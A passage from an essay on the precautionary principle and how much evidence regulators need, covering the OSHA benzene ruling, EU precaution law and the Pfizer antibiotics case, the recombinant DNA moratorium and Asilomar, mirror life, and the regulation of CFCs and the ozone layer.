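OSHA needed better than even confidence in its claim that a risk was significant, but the risk itself could be 0.1%. Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but thought that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. Stevens also suggested giving medical tests to workers exposed to less than the limit, so that OSHA could find out whether it had set the limit too high.

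OSHA lost because it had declined to estimate the risk, although an estimate might have saved the rule. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a chance of at most about one in 2,000 for each worker, half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one worth acting on. OSHA had rejected the calculation because it thought the data too poor. It adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

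To set an exposure limit, OSHA has to show that the danger is large enough to matter and that industry can achieve the limit. The significant-risk test does not require a rule's benefits to exceed its costs. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld cotton dust limits that OSHA had set without comparing the two.

*Ethyl* and *Benzene* interpreted different statutes, and both allow regulators to act before anyone has proved harm. But the *Benzene* standard is much harder to meet for a new technology. OSHA had decades of data on workers exposed to high concentrations of benzene. When a technology has no record of exposure or injury, regulators may be unable to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, however severe the possible harm.

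### The Rio wording and the Commission's conditions

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is narrower than people often assume, because it only stops governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing action. A government can still decline to act because the threat is neither serious nor irreversible, because the measure isn't cost-effective, or because it lacks the capability. Gee criticizes the principle's triple negative and prefers a definition that states positively what precaution justifies.

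Other wordings have caused more confusion. A declaration by ministers of the North Sea countries called for action on potentially damaging substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Critics took this as permission to act without any evidence. Gee replies that the important words are "to prove", because evidence can make a link plausible without proving it.

The European Commission's communication of February 2000 was more specific. A preliminary scientific evaluation must first find "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects may be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. Any measure must then meet further conditions:

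- **Proportionality.** The measure should fit the chosen level of protection. A total ban may be excessive if reducing exposure would be enough.
- **Consistency.** Officials should treat the risk much as they have treated similar risks for which they had full data.
- **Review.** The measure lasts only while the evidence is incomplete and the risk remains too high for society to accept. Officials must revise it as knowledge improves, and may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

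The communication also requires officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and forbids arbitrary discrimination. The review condition affects the evidence threshold most because it keeps the measure temporary, and a temporary measure needs less evidence than a permanent one. WTO rules likewise allow provisional trade restrictions on weaker evidence.

### Pfizer and the limits of conjecture

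European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 Denmark banned one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Danish doctors were not yet using related drugs to treat people but might need them later.

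The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that Denmark's data did not justify the ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed across the EU. Pfizer sued, accusing the EU of pursuing "zero risk".

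The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that, under the court's test, authorities cannot base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, but not conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how serious it would be. They may also depart from scientific advice, because their advisers have no democratic mandate, but their reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the advice.

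The judges gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, and accepted that the EU could protect medicines that doctors still seldom used. An economist might say those medicines had option value. In a companion case the same day, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, although the Council had never consulted the committee about that drug. A court press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), explains that the Council could rely on what scientists already knew about other antibiotics of the same class.

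In *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, Peel describes American and European courts as different in rhetoric but similar in approach. That fits *Ethyl* and *Pfizer*, which both require reasoned evidence but not proof. It fits *Benzene* less well, because a regulator whose own expert committee had found the evidence insufficient would have struggled to show, as that case requires, that a significant risk was more likely than not.

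### Who has to produce the evidence

Moving the burden of proof can change the threshold for action even if the standard of proof stays the same. Suppose a law requires 90% confidence. If regulators must show that a chemical is dangerous, they can restrict it only when the probability of danger reaches 90%. If the manufacturer must show that the chemical is safe, regulators can restrict it whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. With a standard of 50%, the threshold is about the same either way, and the burden matters mainly when there is little evidence, because whoever has to produce it then loses.

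The Swedish law in Gee's table used both standards. Regulators needed only a scientific suspicion to restrict a chemical, and the manufacturer then had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe. OSHA had tried something similar by requiring industry to prove a safe level of benzene. Stevens objected that Congress had shifted the burden of proof in some other laws on toxic substances but not in the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

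Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation since 2006, the burden of proof depends on the decision. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it, with safety data, before they can sell it, a rule known as "no data, no market". To restrict a substance already in use, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. But for the most worrying substances, which the EU places on a special list, companies must apply for permission and show either that they control the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

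Missing data can keep a substance on the market under one procedure and off it under another. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) argues that specific risk assessments require a huge amount of data, which is rarely available, and take up significant government resources. ChemSec campaigns for stricter rules, but companies can make the same complaint when they have to supply the data.

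### Is "enough evidence" a scientific question?

The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) states that value judgements play an important part in precautionary decisions, alongside facts and uncertainties. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can leave those judgements to others.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical question. Rudner's example was that people need much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

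Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions made during research. Pathologists had examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting a borderline slide as cancer makes a false alarm more likely and a missed hazard less likely, but the regulator may see only the total number of cancers.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. The same finding can inform many decisions with different stakes, such as whether to give a batch of vaccine to children or to animals, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. On this view, a toxicologist reports a 5% chance that a chemical causes cancer, and the regulator compares it with a threshold based on costs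 and losses. People who reject the regulator's values can still use the toxicologist's figure.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 5% must accept the hypothesis that the evidence supports 5%. Giving a range, or publishing the results with and without the borderline slides, makes that judgement less consequential but doesn't remove it. Jeffrey's proposal is still useful because it means scientists make fewer value judgements on everyone else's behalf. The EU's committee on animal nutrition did not follow the proposal in the virginiamycin case. Its advice that the data did not justify a ban included its own view of how much evidence a ban requires. If the committee had estimated the chance that resistance would spread to people, the Council could have accepted the estimate and still imposed the ban.

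## Recombinant DNA: a pause on suspicion, eased by experiments

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. No law required a halt, and the experiments had not hurt anybody. Typically, scientists insert a gene from one species into a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid and return the loop to a bacterium, which then copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands.

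Most of this work used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium. Ordinary strains also live in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that a gene for antibiotic resistance could make infections harder to treat, that a gene for a toxin could make a harmless gut bacterium poisonous, and that genes from a tumour virus could give people cancer. To cause an epidemic, an altered bacterium would have to escape from the laboratory, survive outside it (or pass the new gene to a bacterium that could), and then make people ill. In 1974 biologists had hardly any data on how likely these steps were.

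### Pollack's telephone call

The controversy began when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned an experiment, never carried out, to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into E. coli. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In June 1971, Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". He thought it would be a disaster if a virus that researchers were already handling turned out to cause cancer in people.

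Berg had some evidence that SV40 was harmless to people. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that many laboratory workers had handled the virus without ill effects and that some early polio vaccine had accidentally contained it, with no apparent harm. But this evidence didn't show whether gut bacteria carrying the virus's genes would be safe. Berg told Discover that he was annoyed at first, but then decided he couldn't know whether the experiment was "100 percent safe". He suspended the work that winter.

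This standard would stop all research if everyone applied it to everything, but Berg applied it to one line of work in his own laboratory. He lost little by doing so, since Mertz could and did study SV40 in other ways. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz later made the joined DNA but destroyed it rather than put it into bacteria.

In January 1973, Berg and others held a meeting on the safety of tumour-virus research at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg said that making no serious effort to define the hazards would be playing Russian roulette with other people's health. Francis Black of Yale replied that precautions would slow down cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives the research would save. Neither had an estimate of the probability of harm.

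After the meeting, Berg had his staff's blood tested. Everyone had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had been getting out of the test tubes and into people, but nobody was reported ill. The result made escape seem more likely and SV40 less dangerous, although cancer can take many years to appear.

That June, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, the biochemist Herbert Boyer announced that he and the geneticist Stanley Cohen had joined DNA from two antibiotic-resistance plasmids and that bacteria had copied the result. The method was so simple that it worried some of the scientists present. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In the resulting letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that scientists might eventually create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem.

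### What the Berg letter asked for

The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its answer on 26 July 1974. In what became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1.** Making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to form toxins, where those strains did not already have it, or that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature.
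- **Type 2.** Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

They asked researchers to weigh carefully any plans to join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked NIH, the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

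The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that the halt would delay or prevent some worthwhile research. Their evidence was at most a scientific suspicion on David Gee's scale of legal standards. But they asked for only a limited halt, which covered part of the field and was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

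Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium and describes it as the first voluntary one in the history of science. Scientists were probably more willing to comply because they could expect a decision within months.

### Asilomar replaces the halt with containment

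About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Most were molecular biologists, but the organizers also invited lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume behind barriers. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved.

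| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding antibiotic resistance | Defer, if the resistance is new to the bacteria | Moderate- or high-risk containment if the bacteria are established human pathogens |
| Adding toxin genes | Defer, if the toxin is new to the bacteria | Defer |
| Joining whole animal-virus genomes to bacterial DNA | Defer | Moderate-risk containment, and only in weakened bacteria |
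| Joining random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals to bacterial DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk containment, and only in weakened bacteria |

The participants also deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and with cultures of more than 10 litres whose products might be harmful. For animal DNA, the new rules were stricter than the moratorium.

The scientists had said that meeting either of two conditions would end the halt, and Asilomar met only the one about preventing spread. They knew almost as little about the hazards in February 1975 as they had the previous July. But they now thought they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which they expected to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". These bacteria were not yet ready, so experiments with whole tumour viruses still had to wait. Berg and colleagues also insisted that researchers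 test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

Containment also let researchers run experiments to learn about the danger while keeping the possible damage small. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, quoted by Fredrickson, remembered participants wondering how they could find out what the hazards were without experimenting, which meant taking at least a minimum of risk. A complete halt would have prevented accidents but produced little evidence.

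### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. In mid-1976, NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4.

| Level | Main features |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Added precautions, such as safety cabinets for some operations |
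| P3 | Air flows into the whole laboratory, so that microbes don't drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |

The guidelines also assigned a level of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli that is unlikely to colonize the human bowel. EK2 required altering K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 bacteria had to meet the same standard and have their safety confirmed by feeding them to animals.

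Physical containment makes bacteria less likely to escape, and biological containment makes any that do escape less likely to survive. If a worker spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten would survive. Those ten could still multiply in a suitable environment, so the riskiest permitted experiments needed strong barriers of both kinds.

The guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies adopted them, but private companies could still ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached the floor of either house.

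Some local governments did act. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. So residents with no professional stake in the research settled on rules fairly close to the scientists' own, at least on safety.

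### The evidence that lowered the barriers

In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of E. coli K-12. Researchers had grown the strain from a patient's sample in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world had used it for decades. Talbot reports that the experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. If they were right, the most alarming scenario, an epidemic of the laboratory bacterium itself, was close to impossible. But the conclusion didn't cover other strains, and K-12 might still pass a dangerous gene to a hardier bacterium before dying.

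Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, which causes cancer in mice but which nobody had linked to human disease. They put its DNA into weakened E. coli and looked for infection in mice and tumours in hamsters. Mice catch polyoma easily, so they would probably have become infected if the bacteria could transmit the virus.

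Some people thought the test itself was dangerous, and in May 1977 a lawsuit in the name of a child from Frederick, Maryland, sought to stop it. NIH planned to do the work in Frederick, in a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria, and agreed to wait until it had completed an environmental impact statement. In *Mack v. Califano*, Judge Smith (1978) refused to block the experiment. He found that the bacteria were unlikely to escape, would not survive if they did, and carried DNA from a virus with no known role in human disease. The case shows how precautions can delay the evidence that would justify relaxing them.

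To interpret the results, the researchers needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was without bacteria carrying it. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect them. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities did not become infected. This was reassuring about accidental swallowing, but it didn't show what would happen when living bacteria carried the DNA.

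In the team's main experiments, also published in 1979, mice stayed free of polyoma after eating the living bacteria or being injected with them. Some injections of purified recombinant material did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. The polyoma genes were therefore much less dangerous in bacteria than in the virus.

An opinion column in Grist later criticized the choice of bacteria, arguing that a test of danger should use the worst case, a strain likely to thrive and infect its host. That objection is fair if the result is taken as proof that all such experiments were safe. But the guidelines required weakened bacteria for work with tumour viruses, so the team had tested something close to what other laboratories would do. As NIH relaxed the rules and allowed less weakened strains, the case for safety depended more on the Falmouth conclusion about K-12 and less on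 the polyoma result.

NIH made its first major relaxation in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared. The new rules lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. They also let anyone propose further changes, which NIH would publish for comment and the advisory committee would vote on in an open meeting. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments, lowered containment again, and required advance approval for fewer of them. It had also allowed companies to exceed the 10-litre limit to produce human insulin and growth hormone.

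Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones over more than ten years without any demonstrated hazard. Talbot worked for NIH, which both funded and regulated the research, but the record is still strong evidence that the technique was not dangerous in general. It is weaker evidence about the experiments the guidelines had banned, because few people had done them.

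### An unnecessary delay or cheap insurance?

Some biologists thought the episode had been a mistake. *Paul Berg, Nobel biochemist who first spliced DNA, dies at 96* quotes the geneticist Waclaw Szybalski, who said in 1985 that physicists had the atomic bomb on their conscience and chemists had napalm. "Biologists were trying very hard to be guilty of something," he said. In *Mack v. Califano*, the American Society for Microbiology had already told the court that the guidelines were more conservative than necessary.

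Berg disagreed. According to the National Library of Medicine, he later believed that the moratorium slowed research only briefly, that a standard set of rules then helped it proceed safely, and that the technology may owe much of its success to this early caution. He may not always have been so sure. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg reluctant to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

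Whether the precaution was sensible depends on what people knew in 1974, so later evidence of safety does not settle the disagreement. The case for the moratorium itself is good. It lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment, and the feared harm was an epidemic that nobody could have reversed. Even a small probability of that harm would justify such a light restriction.

The guidelines are harder to defend as a minor inconvenience. For years they required many scientists to use special laboratories and obtain approvals, and some researchers found them burdensome enough to break. Yi mentions a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. But NIH lifted the restrictions as evidence came in, though it could probably have lifted them sooner if it had started the risk tests earlier. The Berg letter had called for such tests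 in 1974, and the polyoma results did not come until 1979.

Rules can also help an industry. Scheffler (2025) argues that events around Boston, including local debates about safety, made commercial biotechnology possible there. MIT News' *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) likewise credits public discussion and the resulting regulations with helping the local industry thrive. A company can plan around a known rule more easily than around the threat of a ban. Boston also had Harvard, MIT and their graduates, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from the rules.

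### Who decided, and what they left out

A more suspicious interpretation is that scientists restrained themselves to keep outsiders from imposing restraints. Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organize the 1975 conference, wrote twenty years later that being open had helped scientists avoid restrictive legislation. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) considers Asilomar's real legacy to be this approach to self-regulation more than any specific rule.

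But going public was a risky way to avoid regulation, if that was the scientists' aim. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits after Asilomar, and thought the scientists had jeopardized their own freedom by restricting themselves. Nobody outside biology was demanding rules for recombinant DNA in 1971, when Berg stopped his experiment. The desire for self-regulation explains the form of the rules better than it explains the decision to raise the alarm.

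Some of the people judging the risks also stood to profit from the research. In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Both had signed the Berg letter. Boyer's work to commercialize the techniques led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it control safe use of the technology, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. The patent doesn't prove that Cohen and Boyer's safety concerns were insincere.

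Other critics object that the conference ignored important questions. The Asilomar statement deals with accidents and does not address weapons or other deliberate misuse, the alteration of human genes, or who should own the technology. Scientists had raised some of these questions before. When Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro isolated a single bacterial gene at Harvard in 1969, they used the occasion to warn the public about human genetic manipulation. Mertz, who had taken an MIT course that covered possible military and eugenic uses of gene manipulation, said in 1977 that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefits it.

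A narrow agenda probably made it easier for 150 scientists to reach agreement in four days. It also determined which evidence was relevant. Feeding bacteria to mice can show whether the bacteria spread a virus, but not whether a government will use the technique to make a weapon. The later finding that the work was safe therefore addresses the fear of accidents and leaves the other objections open.

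These criticisms were prominent at the fiftieth anniversary. In Nature, Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) covered what its subtitle calls the "dark side" of the 1975 meeting. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recommended the article under a headline that gave money and politics an even bigger role than the scientists. In February 2025, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to a new meeting at Asilomar, twice the attendance in 1975.

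### Mirror life: a call to stop before anyone can start

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2024, a whole mirror cell seemed at least a decade away.

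In December 2024, dozens of scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, called on their colleagues not to create them. They feared microbes against which "we have no defense", as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* puts it. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to recognize the mirror versions. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either.

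Like the researchers of 1974, the scientists who warned about mirror life proposed restricting their own field before any harm had occurred. But the Berg letter concerned experiments that several laboratories were about to do, whereas the mirror-life warning came years before anyone could build the organism. That makes compliance much easier, since few careers or products depend on mirror cells yet, and the scientists did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules for medicine. They went further than Berg's committee, however, by asking that no one create mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead and rules out the compromise that scientists reached at Asilomar.

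The call had no legal force, and no international ban had followed by the end of 2025. Unlike the later government pauses on pathogen research, it relies on scientists to hold back and on funders to refuse support. Evidence that would justify lifting the restriction may be harder to get than it was for recombinant DNA. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but they can't feed mirror bacteria to mice without first making the bacteria, which they have promised not to do.

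## CFCs and the ozone layer: rules based on a predicted mechanism

In June 1974, a month before the Berg letter, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy part of the ozone layer. Ozone, a form of oxygen, lies mostly in the stratosphere, about 10 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs more than 90% of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. If the layer thinned, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts, but nobody had observed any thinning. Biologists could test some of their fears about recombinant DNA by feeding bacteria to mice, but no laboratory experiment could test a prediction about the whole atmosphere over the next century.

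Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies introduced to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants, such as ammonia (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers soon used them to propel sprays, clean electronics and make foam.

### How a stable gas could destroy ozone

CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them quickly. Molina and Rowland worked out what would happen to them instead:

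1. CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere, and air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO).
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom (O). The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again.

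In symbols, the last two steps are

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Overall, the reactions turn an ozone molecule and a single oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is a catalyst, so it drives the reactions without being used up, and one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Eventually the chlorine reacts with another substance, such as methane, to form a compound that does not destroy ozone, though other reactions can later release it. The amount of ozone lost therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is held in such compounds at any one time.

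The evidence for each link in 1974 was uneven.

| Link | Evidence in 1974 |
|---|---|
| CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere | Measured: James Lovelock had found them in air over the Atlantic |
| They rise high into the stratosphere | Inferred; balloon flights confirmed it in 1975 |
| Ultraviolet light frees their chlorine | Measured in the laboratory |
| Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle | Reaction rates measured in the laboratory, but no measurements of chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere until 1976 |
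| The ozone layer thins | Calculated only |

*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, reports that by 1985 the chemists on an international assessment panel considered it established that CFCs release chlorine and that chlorine destroys ozone in a catalytic cycle. By then the debate was mostly about how much ozone would disappear, which depended on dozens of other reactions and on how air moves between the layers of the atmosphere.

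### A ban with no measured loss

Later in 1974, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Some consumers boycotted the sprays. In 1976 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the danger was real, but advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements before restricting CFCs. Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's Council on Environmental Quality and had spent 26 years at the CFC manufacturer DuPont, said that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty" and wanted regulation immediately.

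In August 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the head of the EPA to propose rules for any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. This threshold follows the reasoning of the *Ethyl* decision on leaded petrol. The EPA had to forecast effects on both the stratosphere and people, but it did not need to observe damage to either.

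In 1978 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFC propellants from nearly all spray cans, with exceptions for essential uses such as medical products. They acted under other laws, on toxic substances and on food and drugs, but relied on the same evidence: a mechanism, laboratory measurements and a computer forecast. Canada and a few Nordic countries adopted similar bans.

The ban is easier to understand as a decision about cost. Sprays for cosmetics and convenience made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and their makers could switch to hydrocarbon gases, pumps or roll-on sticks. The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, where nobody had a credible estimate of the cost of replacing CFCs. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the regulators chose the restriction with the lowest C, which a fairly low probability of harm is enough to justify.

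Most of Europe did less. In 1980 the European Community told its members to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level and not to add production capacity. Use in sprays was already falling, and factories had spare capacity, so total output could still grow. Jacobs (1980) noted in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that a British government report of the time described forecasts of ozone loss as being of doubtful significance.

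CFC producers wanted stronger evidence. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association gave more specific criteria in *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), a paper for a United Nations committee. By then, statisticians could detect a change in total ozone of 1–2% per decade. The association called this ability "an early warning system" and argued that governments could put off decisions until either the theory could support confident predictions or someone measured a significant decline.

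That trigger was clear, and it would have been reasonable for a pollutant that disappears when people stop releasing it. But CFC-12, one of the two most common types, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere on average, and more than a third of it is still there a century after its release. So by the time anyone could measure a decline in ozone, much of the later damage would be unavoidable. The association's plan also depended on ozone thinning gradually and in places where the statisticians would notice.

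Many of the gaps the industry association listed were real. Nobody had yet measured several of the compounds that were supposed to lock up chlorine in the stratosphere. Instruments had found less chlorine monoxide than the models predicted at 25 kilometres and more than they predicted above 40. Measurements of ethane, a gas that chlorine destroys, implied that the lower stratosphere contained only a third as much active chlorine as the models calculated.

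### Forecasts that doubled and then fell

The National Academy published four forecasts in eight years. Each estimated how much ozone would eventually be lost if CFC emissions stayed constant.

| Year of report | Forecast of eventual ozone loss | Measured trend in total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7.5% | No significant decline |
| 1979 | 16.5% | No significant decline |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Up 0.8–1.7% over the 1970s, within the margin of error |
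| 1984 | 2–4% | No significant decline |

The 1982 range matched the one in a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) assessment from the year before. The measurements in that row come from three groups of statisticians, at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton and DuPont. The Chemical Manufacturers Association summarized their results.

Most of the changes in the forecast came from laboratories, where chemists kept remeasuring the speeds of reactions and finding reactions they had missed. For example, around 1980 they found that several reactions involving hydroxyl were faster than they had thought. Hydroxyl is a short-lived molecule that releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, one of the compounds that lock it up. The corrected models had less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, so more chlorine stayed locked up. According to the association, these corrections cut the forecast ozone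 loss from about 10% to about 6% within a year. Several of the corrected speeds were well outside the error ranges in the Academy's 1979 report, so the scientists had also underestimated their uncertainty.

The falling forecasts removed much of the pressure for new rules. In 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, but it let the idea drop. The forecasts were not the only reason, because the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation in general. But expensive changes to refrigeration were hard to justify when the expected harm had shrunk by three-quarters in five years and nobody could measure any. DuPont also stopped most of its work on substitutes in the early 1980s.

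Other gases made the danger look smaller still. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane converts chlorine into a form that doesn't destroy ozone. When Johnston and colleagues included the growth of these gases in their calculations, some combinations produced a small increase in total ozone even with continued CFC use.

These were poor reasons for confidence. The forecasts assumed constant emissions, but other uses of CFCs were growing and had offset the effect of the spray bans. In the 1985 models, nearly doubling the chlorine in the stratosphere, from 8 to 15 parts per billion, more than doubled the loss of ozone. The estimate had also moved from 7.5% to 16.5% to 3% in eight years and could easily move again, which a regulator who looked only at the latest figure would have missed.

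The lack of a measured decline was also weak evidence that CFCs were safe. Calculations from 1979 implied that CFCs should already have destroyed 2.1% of the ozone, and the measurements did count against that figure. But the 1981 models implied a loss so far of only 0.5–0.8%, which was too small for the statisticians to detect. If those models were right, the ozone record would look flat whether or not CFCs were dangerous.

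### The discovery over Antarctica

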